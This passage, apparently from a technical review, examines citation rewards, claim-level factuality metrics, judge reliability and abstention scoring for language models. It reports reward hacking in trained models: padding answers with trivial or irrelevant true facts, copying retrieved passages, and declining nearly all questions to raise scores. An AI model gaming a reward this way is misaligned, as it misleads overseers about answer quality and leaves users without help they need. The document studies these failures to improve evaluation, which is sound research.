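3. An LLM judge reads all the passages cited for a claim together. It sets recall, r, to 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. A claim with no citation gets 1 if the judge thinks it needs none, and 0 otherwise.
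4. The judge sets precision, p, to 1 if the passages are relevant to the claim and 0 if they aren't. A claim with no citation gets 1.
5. The claim's score is 2rp/(r + p), or 0 if both r and p are 0. F is the average score over all claims.

The citation reward is 0.6F + 0.4R. The following table applies it to some invented answers from the tenants' assistant.

| Answer | F | R | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
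| Ten claims that need sources, with no citations | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten claims, each citing a real but irrelevant passage | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| A statement that it found no reliable source, judged to need no citation | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Five supported claims and five citing irrelevant passages | 0.5 | 1 | 0.70 |
| The same ten claims, plus ten supported filler claims | 0.75 | 1 | 0.85 |
| The five supported claims alone | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

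R prevents the model from inventing identifiers, but it rewards citing any passage that the search returned, relevant or not. The assistant that cites the deposits page for a notice period scores 0.40 higher than one that makes the same claims and cites nothing. R also gives an honest admission of failure a lower score than an answer with half its claims unsupported.

The precision term adds very little. A passage that supports a claim is almost always relevant to it, so p is nearly always 1 when r is above 0. When r is 0, the claim scores 0 whatever p is. Because the judge reads the passages together, several irrelevant passages can go unpenalised if they are cited with a good one, though ALCE's stricter precision measure would penalise them. A partially supported claim has r = 0.5 but scores two-thirds when p = 1.

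Because F is an average, filler claims raise it and unsupported claims lower it. The answer that drops its five unsupported claims gets the highest reward in the table. Dropping them is usually right, but one of them might have been the notice period the tenant asked about. The citation reward can't detect this loss, so the main reward's criteria have to detect it.

Copied sentences score well under this citation reward, as they did on ALCE. Shao and colleagues anticipate this and let a language model add criteria during training, including some that penalise copied text. The citation reward does not test whether a passage is correct or whether the model relied on it, so a plausible-looking citation added after the answer is written earns the full reward.

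A separate format reward gives 0.5 for correctly marking the final answer, 0.3 for including at least one citation and 0.2 for making a search. The citation part checks only that a citation is present. The format reward reached its maximum early in training and contributed little after that.

Training can also select for the form of citations before reinforcement learning begins. For supervised fine-tuning, Shao and colleagues collected example reports from GPT-5 and discarded those with incorrectly formatted citations. Software that reads the citations needs them to be formatted correctly, but a team that filters its examples only for format could teach a model to produce correctly formatted citations that don't support its claims.

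### Whether DR Tulu kept the reward

DR Tulu's final reinforcement-learning run lasted 4,000 steps. Shao and colleagues switched the citation reward off after step 650 because it had stopped improving results and its many calls to the judge greatly slowed training. They switched it back on at step 3,350 because citation performance had dropped, and left it on to the end. The reward was active for about a third of the run.

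They also trained two copies from step 650 to step 1,300, one with the citation reward and one without. The copy with the reward averaged 60.6 over four benchmarks, and the other averaged 61.2. Shao and colleagues conclude that the main reward, based on the written criteria, produced most of the model's gains. This is reasonable for overall quality, but the comparison provides little evidence about citations. Only one of the four benchmarks, SQAv2, measured citations separately, and its score averages two citation measures with two others. The copies scored 86.4 with the reward and 86.7 without it, so better content could have hidden worse citations in the copy trained without the reward. The comparison also ended about 2,000 steps before the team decided that the reward was needed again.

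The comparison also doesn't settle whether rewards cause fabrication. Both copies had already trained for 650 steps with the citation reward, which depended partly on whether passages supported the claims. Testing whether rewards cause fabrication would require a copy that was rewarded for unchecked citations.

Over the whole reinforcement-learning stage, citation precision on SQAv2 rose from 65.3 to 90.5 and citation recall from 51.6 to 71.6. A GPT model judged the answers in training and a Gemini model judged the benchmark, so the gain wasn't limited to the judge used in training. Some of the project's other checks were more lenient. One set of instructions for judging cited claims lets a source count as support when only its title is available, provided the title suggests that the source is likely to be relevant. A model could pass that check by citing a paper on the right subject that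 reaches the opposite conclusion.

Companies that build tools for professionals use citation rewards too. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker et al., 2026) describes a family of models that Thomson Reuters developed for legal, tax and journalistic work, with rewards intended to encourage faithful use of sources and accurate citation. The larger model scored 73.7 on factuality, down from 76.2 for the open model it started from, and the smaller one scored 61.1, up from 58.8. The effect of the citation rewards can't be isolated from these scores, because the company changed many other parts of the training at the same time.

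## Scoring the truth of individual claims

A citation check compares a claim with the source the assistant chose, so it misses errors in that source, such as the old guide's wrong notice period. Claim-level scoring can catch these errors because it compares the claim with evidence the evaluator has collected.

To score an answer, a program splits it into short claims, searches for evidence about each one, and judges whether the evidence supports it. The answer's factual precision is P = S/n, where S is the number of supported claims and n is the total number of claims.

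### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known method for scoring individual claims. It splits answers into claims because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

FActScore (Min et al., 2023) tested three systems on biographies of 183 people. Paid annotators checked every claim against English Wikipedia, at about $4 per biography. The average share of supported claims was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT, and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which searched the web. PerplexityAI's citations did not indicate accuracy, since 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported sentences had one.

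The formula gives every claim the same weight, however much harm an error in it could do. It also assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. These assumptions hold fairly well for biographies checked against Wikipedia.

To avoid the cost of annotators, Min and colleagues built an automatic version, in which a language model labels each claim true or false using retrieved Wikipedia passages. They report an error of less than 2 percentage points in the overall score, but only when the best variant is chosen for each system. The variant that came within 1.4 points for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT was 9.9 points too low for PerplexityAI. A small error in the overall score can also hide many wrong labels that cancel out. As the evaluator, ChatGPT labelled individual claims more accurately, but it often gave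 a worse overall score because most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims, so they did not cancel out.

FActScore's claims don't always make sense alone. "His notable film credits include The Game" doesn't identify the actor. SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, rewrites such claims to resolve vague references, drops those it considers irrelevant, and searches Google instead of Wikipedia. It also addresses a weakness that FActScore's creators had acknowledged, which is that an answer with fewer facts can score higher. SAFE sets a budget of K supported claims for a complete answer and calculates

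R_K = min(S/K, 1) and

F1@K = 2·P·R_K / (P + R_K), or 0 if S = 0.

R_K is the recall at budget K, and F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of the models tested, 92.8%, but an F1@64 of only 73.5%, compared with 95.0% for GPT-4 Turbo. A single answer with Haiku's two scores would contain about 39 supported claims, well short of the budget of 64. F1@K also depends heavily on K, and GPT-4 Turbo's score fell to 66.4% when K was 178.

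Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) point out in *VERISCORE* that SAFE still extracts almost everything in a text, including "3.2 is a number" and "I am 1000% better". SAFE also split one statement about Longwood House into four overlapping claims: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, each describing one event or state with the details needed to identify it. The extracting model receives the neighbouring sentences, so it can fill in names without a separate rewriting step.

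Three raters preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's in 93% of 360 judgements. The raters were instructed to choose the list with the least unverifiable content, which VeriScore was designed to produce, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. The comparison also left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money.

An answer can get a low VeriScore without being false, because VeriScore counts claims as unsupported when the evidence is inconclusive. When annotators compared 320 claims with search results, they found support for 55%, a contradiction for only nine claims, and inconclusive evidence for the rest. VeriScore checks claims against the titles and snippets of up to ten search results, so an answer can easily lose points for stating a correct but obscure rule about tenancies.

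Song and colleagues set K for each subject area to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they compared. Adding a few wordy models to the comparison can raise K and lower the other models' scores. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs VeriScore with GPT-5 as the judge, uses the median number of *supported* claims instead. Scores from two studies are comparable only if both used the same K.

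### Raising the score without improving the answer

Suppose the tenants' assistant makes ten claims about an eviction notice, and the evidence supports six. A new version keeps all ten and adds ten trivial truths, such as "A tenancy involves a landlord and a tenant", so 16 of its 20 claims are supported. The table compares this with two other ways of changing the answer.

| Answer | Supported claims | Precision | F1@10 | F1@20 |
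|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 of 10 | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Ten trivial truths added | 16 of 20 | 80% | 89% | 80% |
| Only the three safest claims kept | 3 of 3 | 100% | 46% | 26% |
| All four errors corrected | 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% | 67% |

The padded answer still contains all four errors, and the tenant has twice as much to read. F1@K penalises the very short answer, as intended, but it increases the reward for padding. With K = 20, adding trivial truths raises the score more than correcting every error does. If K is larger than the number of useful claims an answer could make, filler is the easiest way to reach it. The usual prompts may encourage this. *FactAlign* (2024) follows SAFE in asking the model for as many details and examples as possible.

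A model can also repeat a safe fact in different words, or replace a risky claim with a vague one. "Your landlord must give you notice" is easier to support than a claim that specifies the number of weeks, but it is much less useful. Precision also doesn't measure how much an answer leaves out. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but omits how she returned to the line of succession. Two small models they tested, Alpaca and Vicuna, both scored about 40%, although Vicuna's biographies contained about 46 facts and Alpaca's about 17.

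### Counting only informative and distinct claims

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) designed Core, a filter against padding and repetition. It runs after an answer has been split into claims and before the claims are checked. The evaluator lists background facts that hold for almost any answer of that kind, such as "this person exists" for a biography. A language model then estimates the probability of each claim given those facts, and the claim's weight is the negative logarithm of that probability. Core drops claims that the background facts make nearly certain, because their weight is close to zero.

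Core selects the set of remaining claims with the greatest total weight in which no claim implies another. This removes paraphrases and the overlapping claims about Longwood House. Core also requires a certain share of the selected claims to follow from the sentences they came from, because splitting can introduce errors. In the worked example, a perfect filter would remove the ten trivial truths and return precision to 60%.

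The weights also help against hedged guesses. If an answer claims that a coin landed both heads and tails, a program that splits the claim in two will count one of the parts as true. Core keeps a combined claim whole when it is less probable than the product of its parts' probabilities, as this one is, and the whole claim is false.

To test the filter, Jiang and colleagues trained two models to write biographies full of obvious or repeated facts. One was a version of Mistral with 7 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-2, a much older and weaker model. These are their factual precision scores:

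| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated facts | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Without Core, GPT-2 could outscore an ordinary Mistral model with output that had almost no content. Repetition worked less well for GPT-2, probably because a model must first produce at least one correct fact to repeat.

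In another test, the team took ordinary biographies, made about half of the supported claims false, and then added obvious or repeated sentences. With enough padding, the damaged biographies scored higher than the originals on FActScore, but they never did with Core.

On medical questions scored with SAFE, the Core filter lowered the score of ordinary answers from 83.4% to 71.3%, so it must have removed supported claims at a higher rate than unsupported ones. Some of the supported claims it removed may have been obvious, but the team didn't ask people to judge which claims deserved to count. A housing lawyer might treat "a landlord needs a legal ground to evict" as background, but it could be the most useful sentence in the answer for a tenant. Core also keeps specific, distinct facts that don't address the question, unless the evaluator turns on its optional relevance check.

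### How well the judges judge

Counting the right claims doesn't help if the judge labels them incorrectly. Three studies compared automatic judges' verdicts with human labels. None of them trained a model to score well with the judges, so the errors they found occur even without such training.

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six metrics that score a summary against its source document. QuestEval generates and answers questions, SummaC-Conv uses an entailment model, and UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck are models trained for this kind of evaluation. The sixth, ChatGPT-DA, prompts GPT-4o-mini for a score.

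They first trained a small classifier to predict the human labels from surface features such as word overlap. They called a summary easy if the classifier was confident and right, and hard if it was confident and wrong. All six metrics did much worse on the hard summaries. The hard set probably also contains more than its share of human labelling mistakes, because it consists of cases where the classifier confidently disagreed with the label. But the drop suggests that the metrics depend partly on the same surface features.

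The pair then compared how human corrections and harmless edits, such as paraphrases, affected the metrics' scores. QuestEval's scores barely responded to the corrections. For the other metrics except ChatGPT-DA, adding a random sentence from the source to an inconsistent summary often raised the score at least as much as correcting the error did. MiniCheck and UniEval also gave lower scores to sentences that had been reworded with a "not" but kept the same meaning.

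Text with no content could also raise scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the fragment "the document discusses", submitted in place of a summary, scored over 0.2 higher than the real summary on SummaC-Conv and the three specialised models. Adding a stock phrase to the end of a summary raised scores on the same four metrics by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting the summary's errors. In one example, which Ramprasad and Wallace say they picked for its effect, such a fragment raised MiniCheck's score for a claim about the "structural memory" of water from 0.005 to 0.49.

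These phrases hardly affected ChatGPT-DA, but altering the source document to contradict well-known facts did. In 3.1% of cases, up from 0.2%, it ranked a summary that was true in reality above one that the document supported. Such reversals are still rare, but they could affect the tenants' assistant after a change in the law, if the judge relies on the old notice period.

Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested five judges on 11 datasets, which they divided into 14. Leaderboards rank these judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they reject. GPT-4 Turbo scores 76.2% on this measure, and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a much smaller specialised model, scores 77.4%. But on five of the 14 datasets, the two judges agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them rejected. A team looking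 for its assistant's mistakes would therefore find quite different ones depending on which judge it used.

Judges with similar accuracy can also produce different estimates of a system's error rate. On summaries of media interviews, all five judges had a balanced accuracy of 68–72%, yet three underestimated the error rates and two overestimated them. GPT-4 Turbo's estimates were up to 12.9 percentage points too low for single claims and up to 29.8 points too low for whole summaries. The gap is larger for summaries because a summary counts as supported only if every claim in it does.

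GPT-4 Turbo was wrong about whether the difference between two systems was statistically significant in 26% of comparisons, and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B was wrong in 20%. No judge significantly favoured one system when the human labels showed that the other was clearly better.

The judges tended to accept errors in text copied closely from the source and to reject correct paraphrases. In the summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims that overlapped most with the source. Judges that read a long document in pieces also had trouble with claims that combine facts from distant parts of it. These biases favour an assistant that copies sentences over one that explains them.

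Godbole and Jia reduced the errors in estimated rates by adjusting the score at which the judge accepts a claim. They chose this cut-off using labelled answers from one system and tested it on five others. The average error fell on all four datasets, in one case from 14.4 points to 3.4. Choosing the cut-off with the best balanced accuracy made the estimates worse on all four. A team that wants to know its assistant's error rate should therefore tune the judge to estimate that rate accurately.

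*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison, covering six types of metric, four datasets, 37 language models and five methods of generating text. GPT-4's verdicts agreed best with human labels, averaging 0.74 on a scale where chance is a little over 0.5. A combination of five metrics, including GPT-4, averaged 0.72, and UniEval's consistency score averaged 0.50, no better than chance. The gap between 0.74 and 0.72 means little because the study used one measure of agreement for yes-or-no verdicts and another for continuous scores. But GPT-4's results varied much less across datasets, from 0.66 to 0.84, compared with 0.42 to 0.96 for the combination.

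Two of the weaker metrics scored reasonably well on some data only because they rejected every answer, and most of those answers were unsupported. An evaluator can detect this problem by testing a metric on some answers that are known to be good.

Prompted language models performed best overall, since they agreed most closely with people in one study and resisted meaningless phrases in another. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B was as accurate as GPT-4 Turbo on average, so accuracy doesn't depend on size alone. All the judges date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. A team still needs to test its chosen judge on its own material, because none of these judges was equally reliable on every dataset.

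### Declining to answer

An assistant can also avoid errors by saying that it doesn't know, and every score has to give that reply some value. Most benchmarks give it zero, the same as a wrong answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know", and they argue that this kind of scoring teaches models to guess. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, which is never less than the 0 points for abstaining.

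They propose subtracting points for wrong answers. Let a correct answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c. The expected score of an answer is then

p − (1 − p)c.

To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence t, the evaluator chooses c so that answering and abstaining are equally good when p = t. Setting t − (1 − t)c = 0 gives

c = t/(1 − t).

With this penalty, the expected score is (p − t)/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but by its own formula that corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.)

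Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the threshold in the instructions so that a model can adapt to it. They also want this scoring in the main benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence if all the other benchmarks still rewarded guessing. The argument also applies to assistants that search, because guessing still raises their expected score when the search finds nothing.

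The proof is simple and sound, but it shows the best strategy for a test-taker, not how strongly benchmark scores influence what developers train. The penalty also works only if the model can accurately estimate its chance of being right. A model that estimates an 80% chance but is right half the time will answer at t = 0.75 and lose a point per question on average.

Leaving abstentions out of the calculation creates the opposite problem. Suppose the housing assistant is asked 100 questions. Its confidence is 100% for ten answers, 88% for fifty and 30% for forty, and these levels match how often it is right. The table shows the expected results of three policies.

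| Policy | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, of all | Right, of attempted | Score with c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 66 | 34 | 0 | 66% | 66% | −36 |
| Answer when at least 88% sure | 54 | 6 | 40 | 54% | 90% | 36 |
| Answer only when certain | 10 | 0 | 90 | 10% | 100% | 10 |

Each of the last three columns has a different winner. If the team reported only accuracy on attempted questions, it could reach 100% by declining to answer nine out of ten tenants. The legal model trained to produce citations and jargon showed the same pattern.

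FActScore does not penalise a model for declining to answer, because it averages only over the prompts that the model answers. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the biographies and InstructGPT 0.5%. Counting those as zero would lower ChatGPT's score from 58.3% to 50.0% and InstructGPT's from 42.5% to 42.3%, cutting the gap by about half. Min and colleagues recommend publishing the share of abstentions and the average number of facts alongside the score. The effect of declining also depends on the judge. Kulkarni and colleagues found that Gemma models often declined to answer, which raised their scores from GPT-4 but lowered them on a metric based on similarity to the source.

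VeriScore errs the other way. Its F1@K is 0 for an answer with no supported claims, so an honest "I don't know" does no better than ten inventions. It also rewards guessing within an answer. As long as S is no larger than K, the formula simplifies to

F1@K = 2S/(n + K).

Until the answer reaches the budget, adding a claim raises the expected score whenever the claim's chance of being supported is more than half the current score. For example, an answer with an F1@K of 60% gains, on average, from adding a claim that is only 31% likely to be supported. If the score were plain precision, also at 60%, the claim would have to be more than 60% likely to be supported.

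As Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, no single penalty in a general benchmark fits every use, but the housing team has only one use to consider. It can ask the lawyer how much worse a wrong notice period is than a referral to an adviser, and set c accordingly. A single c would still penalise a wrong office address as heavily as a wrong notice period, so the team may want a larger penalty for wrong claims that could lead to someone losing their home.

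## Training a model against a factuality score

Padding and well-timed refusals matter much more when a developer uses a factuality score as a reward, because training can turn a pattern seen in one answer out of fifty into the model's usual way of answering.

### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on a reward based on VeriScore. The original VeriScore software took about two minutes to check one answer, which was too slow for training. The team cut this to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel.

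An early version of the model learned to raise its factuality score by adding correct facts that barely addressed the question. When the team asked who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and went on to give a long series of correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and almost entirely true, but it included hardly anything about Wildes.

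The team designed a reward with three terms to prevent this. If the evidence supports S of an answer's n claims, the reward is

S/(n + 1) + λ ln(1 + S) + μw.

The first term is factual precision, with 1 added to the denominator so that an answer with no claims doesn't cause a division by zero. The second rewards detail. In the third, w is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise, so this term is a proxy for relevance and general quality. The developer sets the weights λ and μ. An answer in the wrong format gets −1 instead.

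The table gives results for different versions of the reward, averaged over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
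| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model with the highest precision had the lowest win rate. When Chen and colleagues examined its answers, they found general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. Adding the relevance term lowered precision by less than two points and raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4%. The team chose that version as its main model, so the final reward has no detail term.

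The problem returned in the last row because of the weights. With λ = 0.1, increasing an answer's supported claims from 10 to 44 adds 0.14 to its score through the detail term, more than the 0.1 it could lose by becoming irrelevant. With λ = 0.01, the same increase adds only 0.014.

Fine-tuning the model on the most precise of ten sampled answers made its answers less detailed, and the number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 30.0, although rewarding precision alone might be expected to shorten answers. The extra 1 in the denominator may partly explain the increase, since an answer with a single true claim scores only ½, while one with 28 supported claims out of 40 scores 28/41, or 0.68. Filler also raises precision directly, so a model that can produce safe facts can improve its score without shortening its answers.

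Preference training reached almost the same precision as reinforcement learning, 67.8%, but a lower win rate, only 37.8%. The team had used only pairs of answers whose lengths differed by 10% or less, so that the model wouldn't simply learn to write less, but this evidently didn't protect the quality of the answers.

The evaluation was partly independent of the training. The team scored the final answers with the original VeriScore software, which uses different language models from the fast version, and replaced the small judge used in training with GPT-4o. But both versions of VeriScore count a true, irrelevant claim as a success, so filler can show up in the win rates but not in the precision figures. The win rates depend on one LLM judge, and Chen and colleagues did not have people check the answers because of the cost. On the benchmark where precision rose most, from 22.2% to 54.8%,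 GPT-4o preferred the trained model only 47.1% of the time.

### Five methods on one benchmark

Developers of factuality training usually test their method on their own choice of model, questions and score, which makes the published gains hard to compare. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five methods, first in their original setups and then all on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One was Chen and colleagues' method, which they call FactGRPO. Of the other four, FLAME and FactAlign train on answers that a program has already ranked or labelled for factuality, while KnowRL and FAITH use reinforcement learning on short questions with known answers.

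The reproduction team did not fully reproduce any method's published results. FLAME again improved factuality, but the claim that it does so without making answers less helpful did not hold. Its win rate was 37.7%, compared with the published 51.2%. The published FactAlign model beat the model it started from by 2.7 points on F1@100, but when the team trained a smaller version without part of the original data, the score fell by 2.6 points.

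These are the results on the common benchmark for 490 biography requests, scored with VeriScore. For the last two columns, a language model first removed the claims that don't address the request.

| Model | Supported claims | Precision | Precision, relevant claims | F1@20, relevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 32.5% |
| FLAME | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 32.4% |
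| FactAlign | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 32.6% |
| KnowRL | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 29.1% |
| FactGRPO | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 34.2% |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 3.6% |

FAITH has the highest precision because it writes almost nothing. Its biographies averaged 3 words, compared with 274 for the original model. The supervised fine-tuning stage before reinforcement learning probably caused this, because it used short answers to quiz-style questions and biographies were already down to 3 words after it. On a second set of general requests, FAITH's precision was 10% when the team scored answers with no claims as zero and 78% when it excluded them, so readers who saw only one figure could reach opposite conclusions depending on which they saw.

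Besides FAITH, only FactGRPO improved significantly in the long-form tests, and only on F1@20 for relevant claims, where it gained 1.7 points. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, FactGRPO lost 18 points of accuracy and FAITH lost 25. Both losses were already present after supervised fine-tuning, so the rewards didn't cause them.

KnowRL's reward gives 2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. An answer with probability p of being right therefore scores 3p − 1 on average, so declining scores higher whenever p is below two-thirds. That threshold could be sensible for legal advice. But a small model's answers to hard questions rarely have a two-thirds chance of being right, and in four of the five training runs the model ended up declining 97–100% of the time. The fifth run avoided this by combining a preliminary round of fine-tuning with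 the learning rate given in the KnowRL paper, which is a tenth of the rate in the published code.

The published KnowRL model has a related problem. On a set of 500 short factual questions, its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, much as reported. But it declined 93% of the questions, up from 10%, and the number it answered correctly fell from nine to two.

### Whether training produced the filler

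In their first FactGRPO run, Amatya and colleagues found answers much like the one about Leon Wildes. Asked about Diego Suarez, a garden designer, the model said it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 on the precision term. An answer about Suarez himself, with 24 of its 40 claims supported, would score 0.59 on precision and at most another 0.1 for relevance. The useless answer therefore gets the higher reward even with the relevance term included.

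This shows that filler raises the reward, but not that training on the reward produced filler. The original model also writes filler. On biographies, removing irrelevant claims lowered the original model's precision by about 7 points and FactGRPO's by 4. On the general requests, it lowered the original model's precision by 13 points and FactGRPO's by 15. The falling win rates in the ablation by Chen and colleagues are better evidence that training can make filler more common.

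The reproduction of FactGRPO was also much smaller than the original. The team trained for 400 steps, about 11% of the published number, and changed only an adapter, a small set of added weights, instead of the whole model. The average reward rose only from 0.70 in the first 80 steps to 0.72 in the last. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on general requests, compared with published gains of about 20 points on each. Because the reward rose so little, the run provides little evidence about what happens when it rises a great deal.

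Amatya and colleagues acknowledge these limits. Their common benchmark also used a single 8-billion-parameter model and one training run per method, so it doesn't rule out gains in larger models or with longer training. But the large gain Chen and colleagues reported still lacks independent confirmation.

### How far the score depends on the scorer

Scoring decisions often changed the results more than any training method did. For example, excluding irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4–7 points on biographies and 11–15 points on the general requests for every model that answered at length.

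The choice of evidence mattered even more. When the team checked biography claims against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about twenty points, and FactGRPO went from slightly below the original model to significantly above it. The Wikipedia passages supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web results had supported. A fact that is missing from an encyclopaedia article may still be true, so neither figure is simply the correct one.

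The choice of K in F1@K also affects the results. The original model scored 44% at K = 5 and 33% at K = 29 on the same biographies. FactGRPO's small gain on relevant claims was significant at K = 20 but not at K = 23. Repeating the scoring can change the results too, because two runs of VeriScore extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of the answers.

To check the automatic labels, two of the researchers independently labelled the same 300 claims without seeing those labels. They agreed on 78% of the claims they both judged for support. Where they agreed, VeriScore matched them 84% of the time. It was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Similarly, the relevance filter was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so the drops in precision from removing irrelevant claims are probably overstated.

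The study's authors did the checking themselves, on a sample with equal numbers of each kind of automatic label, so the overall agreement rates don't apply to all claims. But the direction of the errors matters for training, because if a reward often rejects true claims when it can't find evidence for them, a model can raise its score by keeping to facts that many websites repeat.

### Why a support reward pays for copying

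An assistant that searches before it answers can earn credit more easily by copying what it finds. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied a reward equal to the share of an answer's sentences that a checking model classified as supported by the retrieved passages.

They call a sentence copied if at least half of its words lie in exact matches, five words or longer, with the passages. Every other sentence is authored. Suppose an answer has n sentences, of which n_c are copied and n_a are authored, and the checker accepts a share s_c of the copied ones and s_a of the authored ones. The reward is then

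R = (n_c s_c + n_a s_a)/n.

Writing ρ for n_c/n, the share of sentences that are copied, gives

R = ρs_c + (1 − ρ)s_a = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a).

If the checker accepts copied sentences at a higher rate (s_c) than authored ones (s_a), the reward rises with every sentence the model copies instead of writing. In answers from Qwen3.5-9B to the ASQA questions, the checker accepted 95.8% of copied sentences and 84.7% of authored ones. The average reward would therefore be 0.847 for an answer with no copying, 0.90 for one that is half copied, and 0.958 for one that is all copied, though the model's own sentences would be no more reliable.

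The gap also appeared almost everywhere with two other checkers, and people who had labelled a large set of answers for an earlier project found errors in 12.2% of authored sentences and 1.9% of copied ones. The gap matters even before any training, because when Pham and colleagues picked the highest-scoring of eight answers, copying rose for every model and every set of questions.

They then trained Qwen3.5-9B to raise the reward. The table reports the share of supported authored sentences that are vacuous, meaning that the checker accepts them when given only the question. An example is "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. The table also reports exact match, the share of ASQA's expected short answers that appear in the text.

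| Training | Reward | Words copied | Length in words | Vacuous | Declined | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| Support reward | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| With a KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| With KL and copy penalties | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |
| Preference training | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8 |

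With the support reward alone, four out of five answers contained no sentence that the model had written itself. The final reward was higher than the 95.8 expected if copying had succeeded at the same rate as before, so the model must also have become more selective about what it copied. It also wrote much less. Llama-3.1-8B instead settled on sentences such as "A song was released", which scored 99.8 on the reward and 0.5 on exact match.

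The two penalties mostly changed which shortcut the model took. The KL penalty kept copying near its original level, but the model declined more than twice as often and wrote shorter, less informative answers. A penalty on copied words reduced copying, but the model then declined almost two-thirds of the questions. Refusals avoided this penalty because they copy nothing, and the checker must have accepted most of them, since the average reward was still 92. Across all the models and question sets tested, 47% of the refusals under the copy penalty were for questions that the passages at least partly answered.

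Pham and colleagues argue that a stronger KL penalty wouldn't solve this. In theory, the best policy under such a penalty gives each answer y a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) × e^(R(y)/β),

where π_ref(y) is the answer's probability under the original model and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose one answer scores 0.1 higher than another. With β = 0.04, the policy multiplies the odds in its favour by about 12, and with β = 0.4 by about 1.3. The factor is the same whether the extra 0.1 came from copying or from a better-supported explanation, so a larger β shrinks the good changes along with the bad ones.

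### Crediting each sentence separately

Ordinary GRPO raises or lowers the probability of all the sentences in an answer together. For example, if one answer has three supported sentences, one of them copied, and another has two well-supported authored sentences and one unsupported one, their rewards are 1 and ⅔. Training then makes every sentence in the first answer more likely, including the copied one, and every sentence in the second less likely, including the two good ones. Among sentences in real samples whose probability changed, GRPO raised the probability of 72.0% of the copied sentences and 75.5% of the authored sentences that the passages supported but the question alone did not.

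Pham and colleagues replaced this with what they call authored-sentence credit. A sentence earns nothing if it is copied or vacuous. Otherwise its credit is

max{0, 1 − ln p / ln 0.5},

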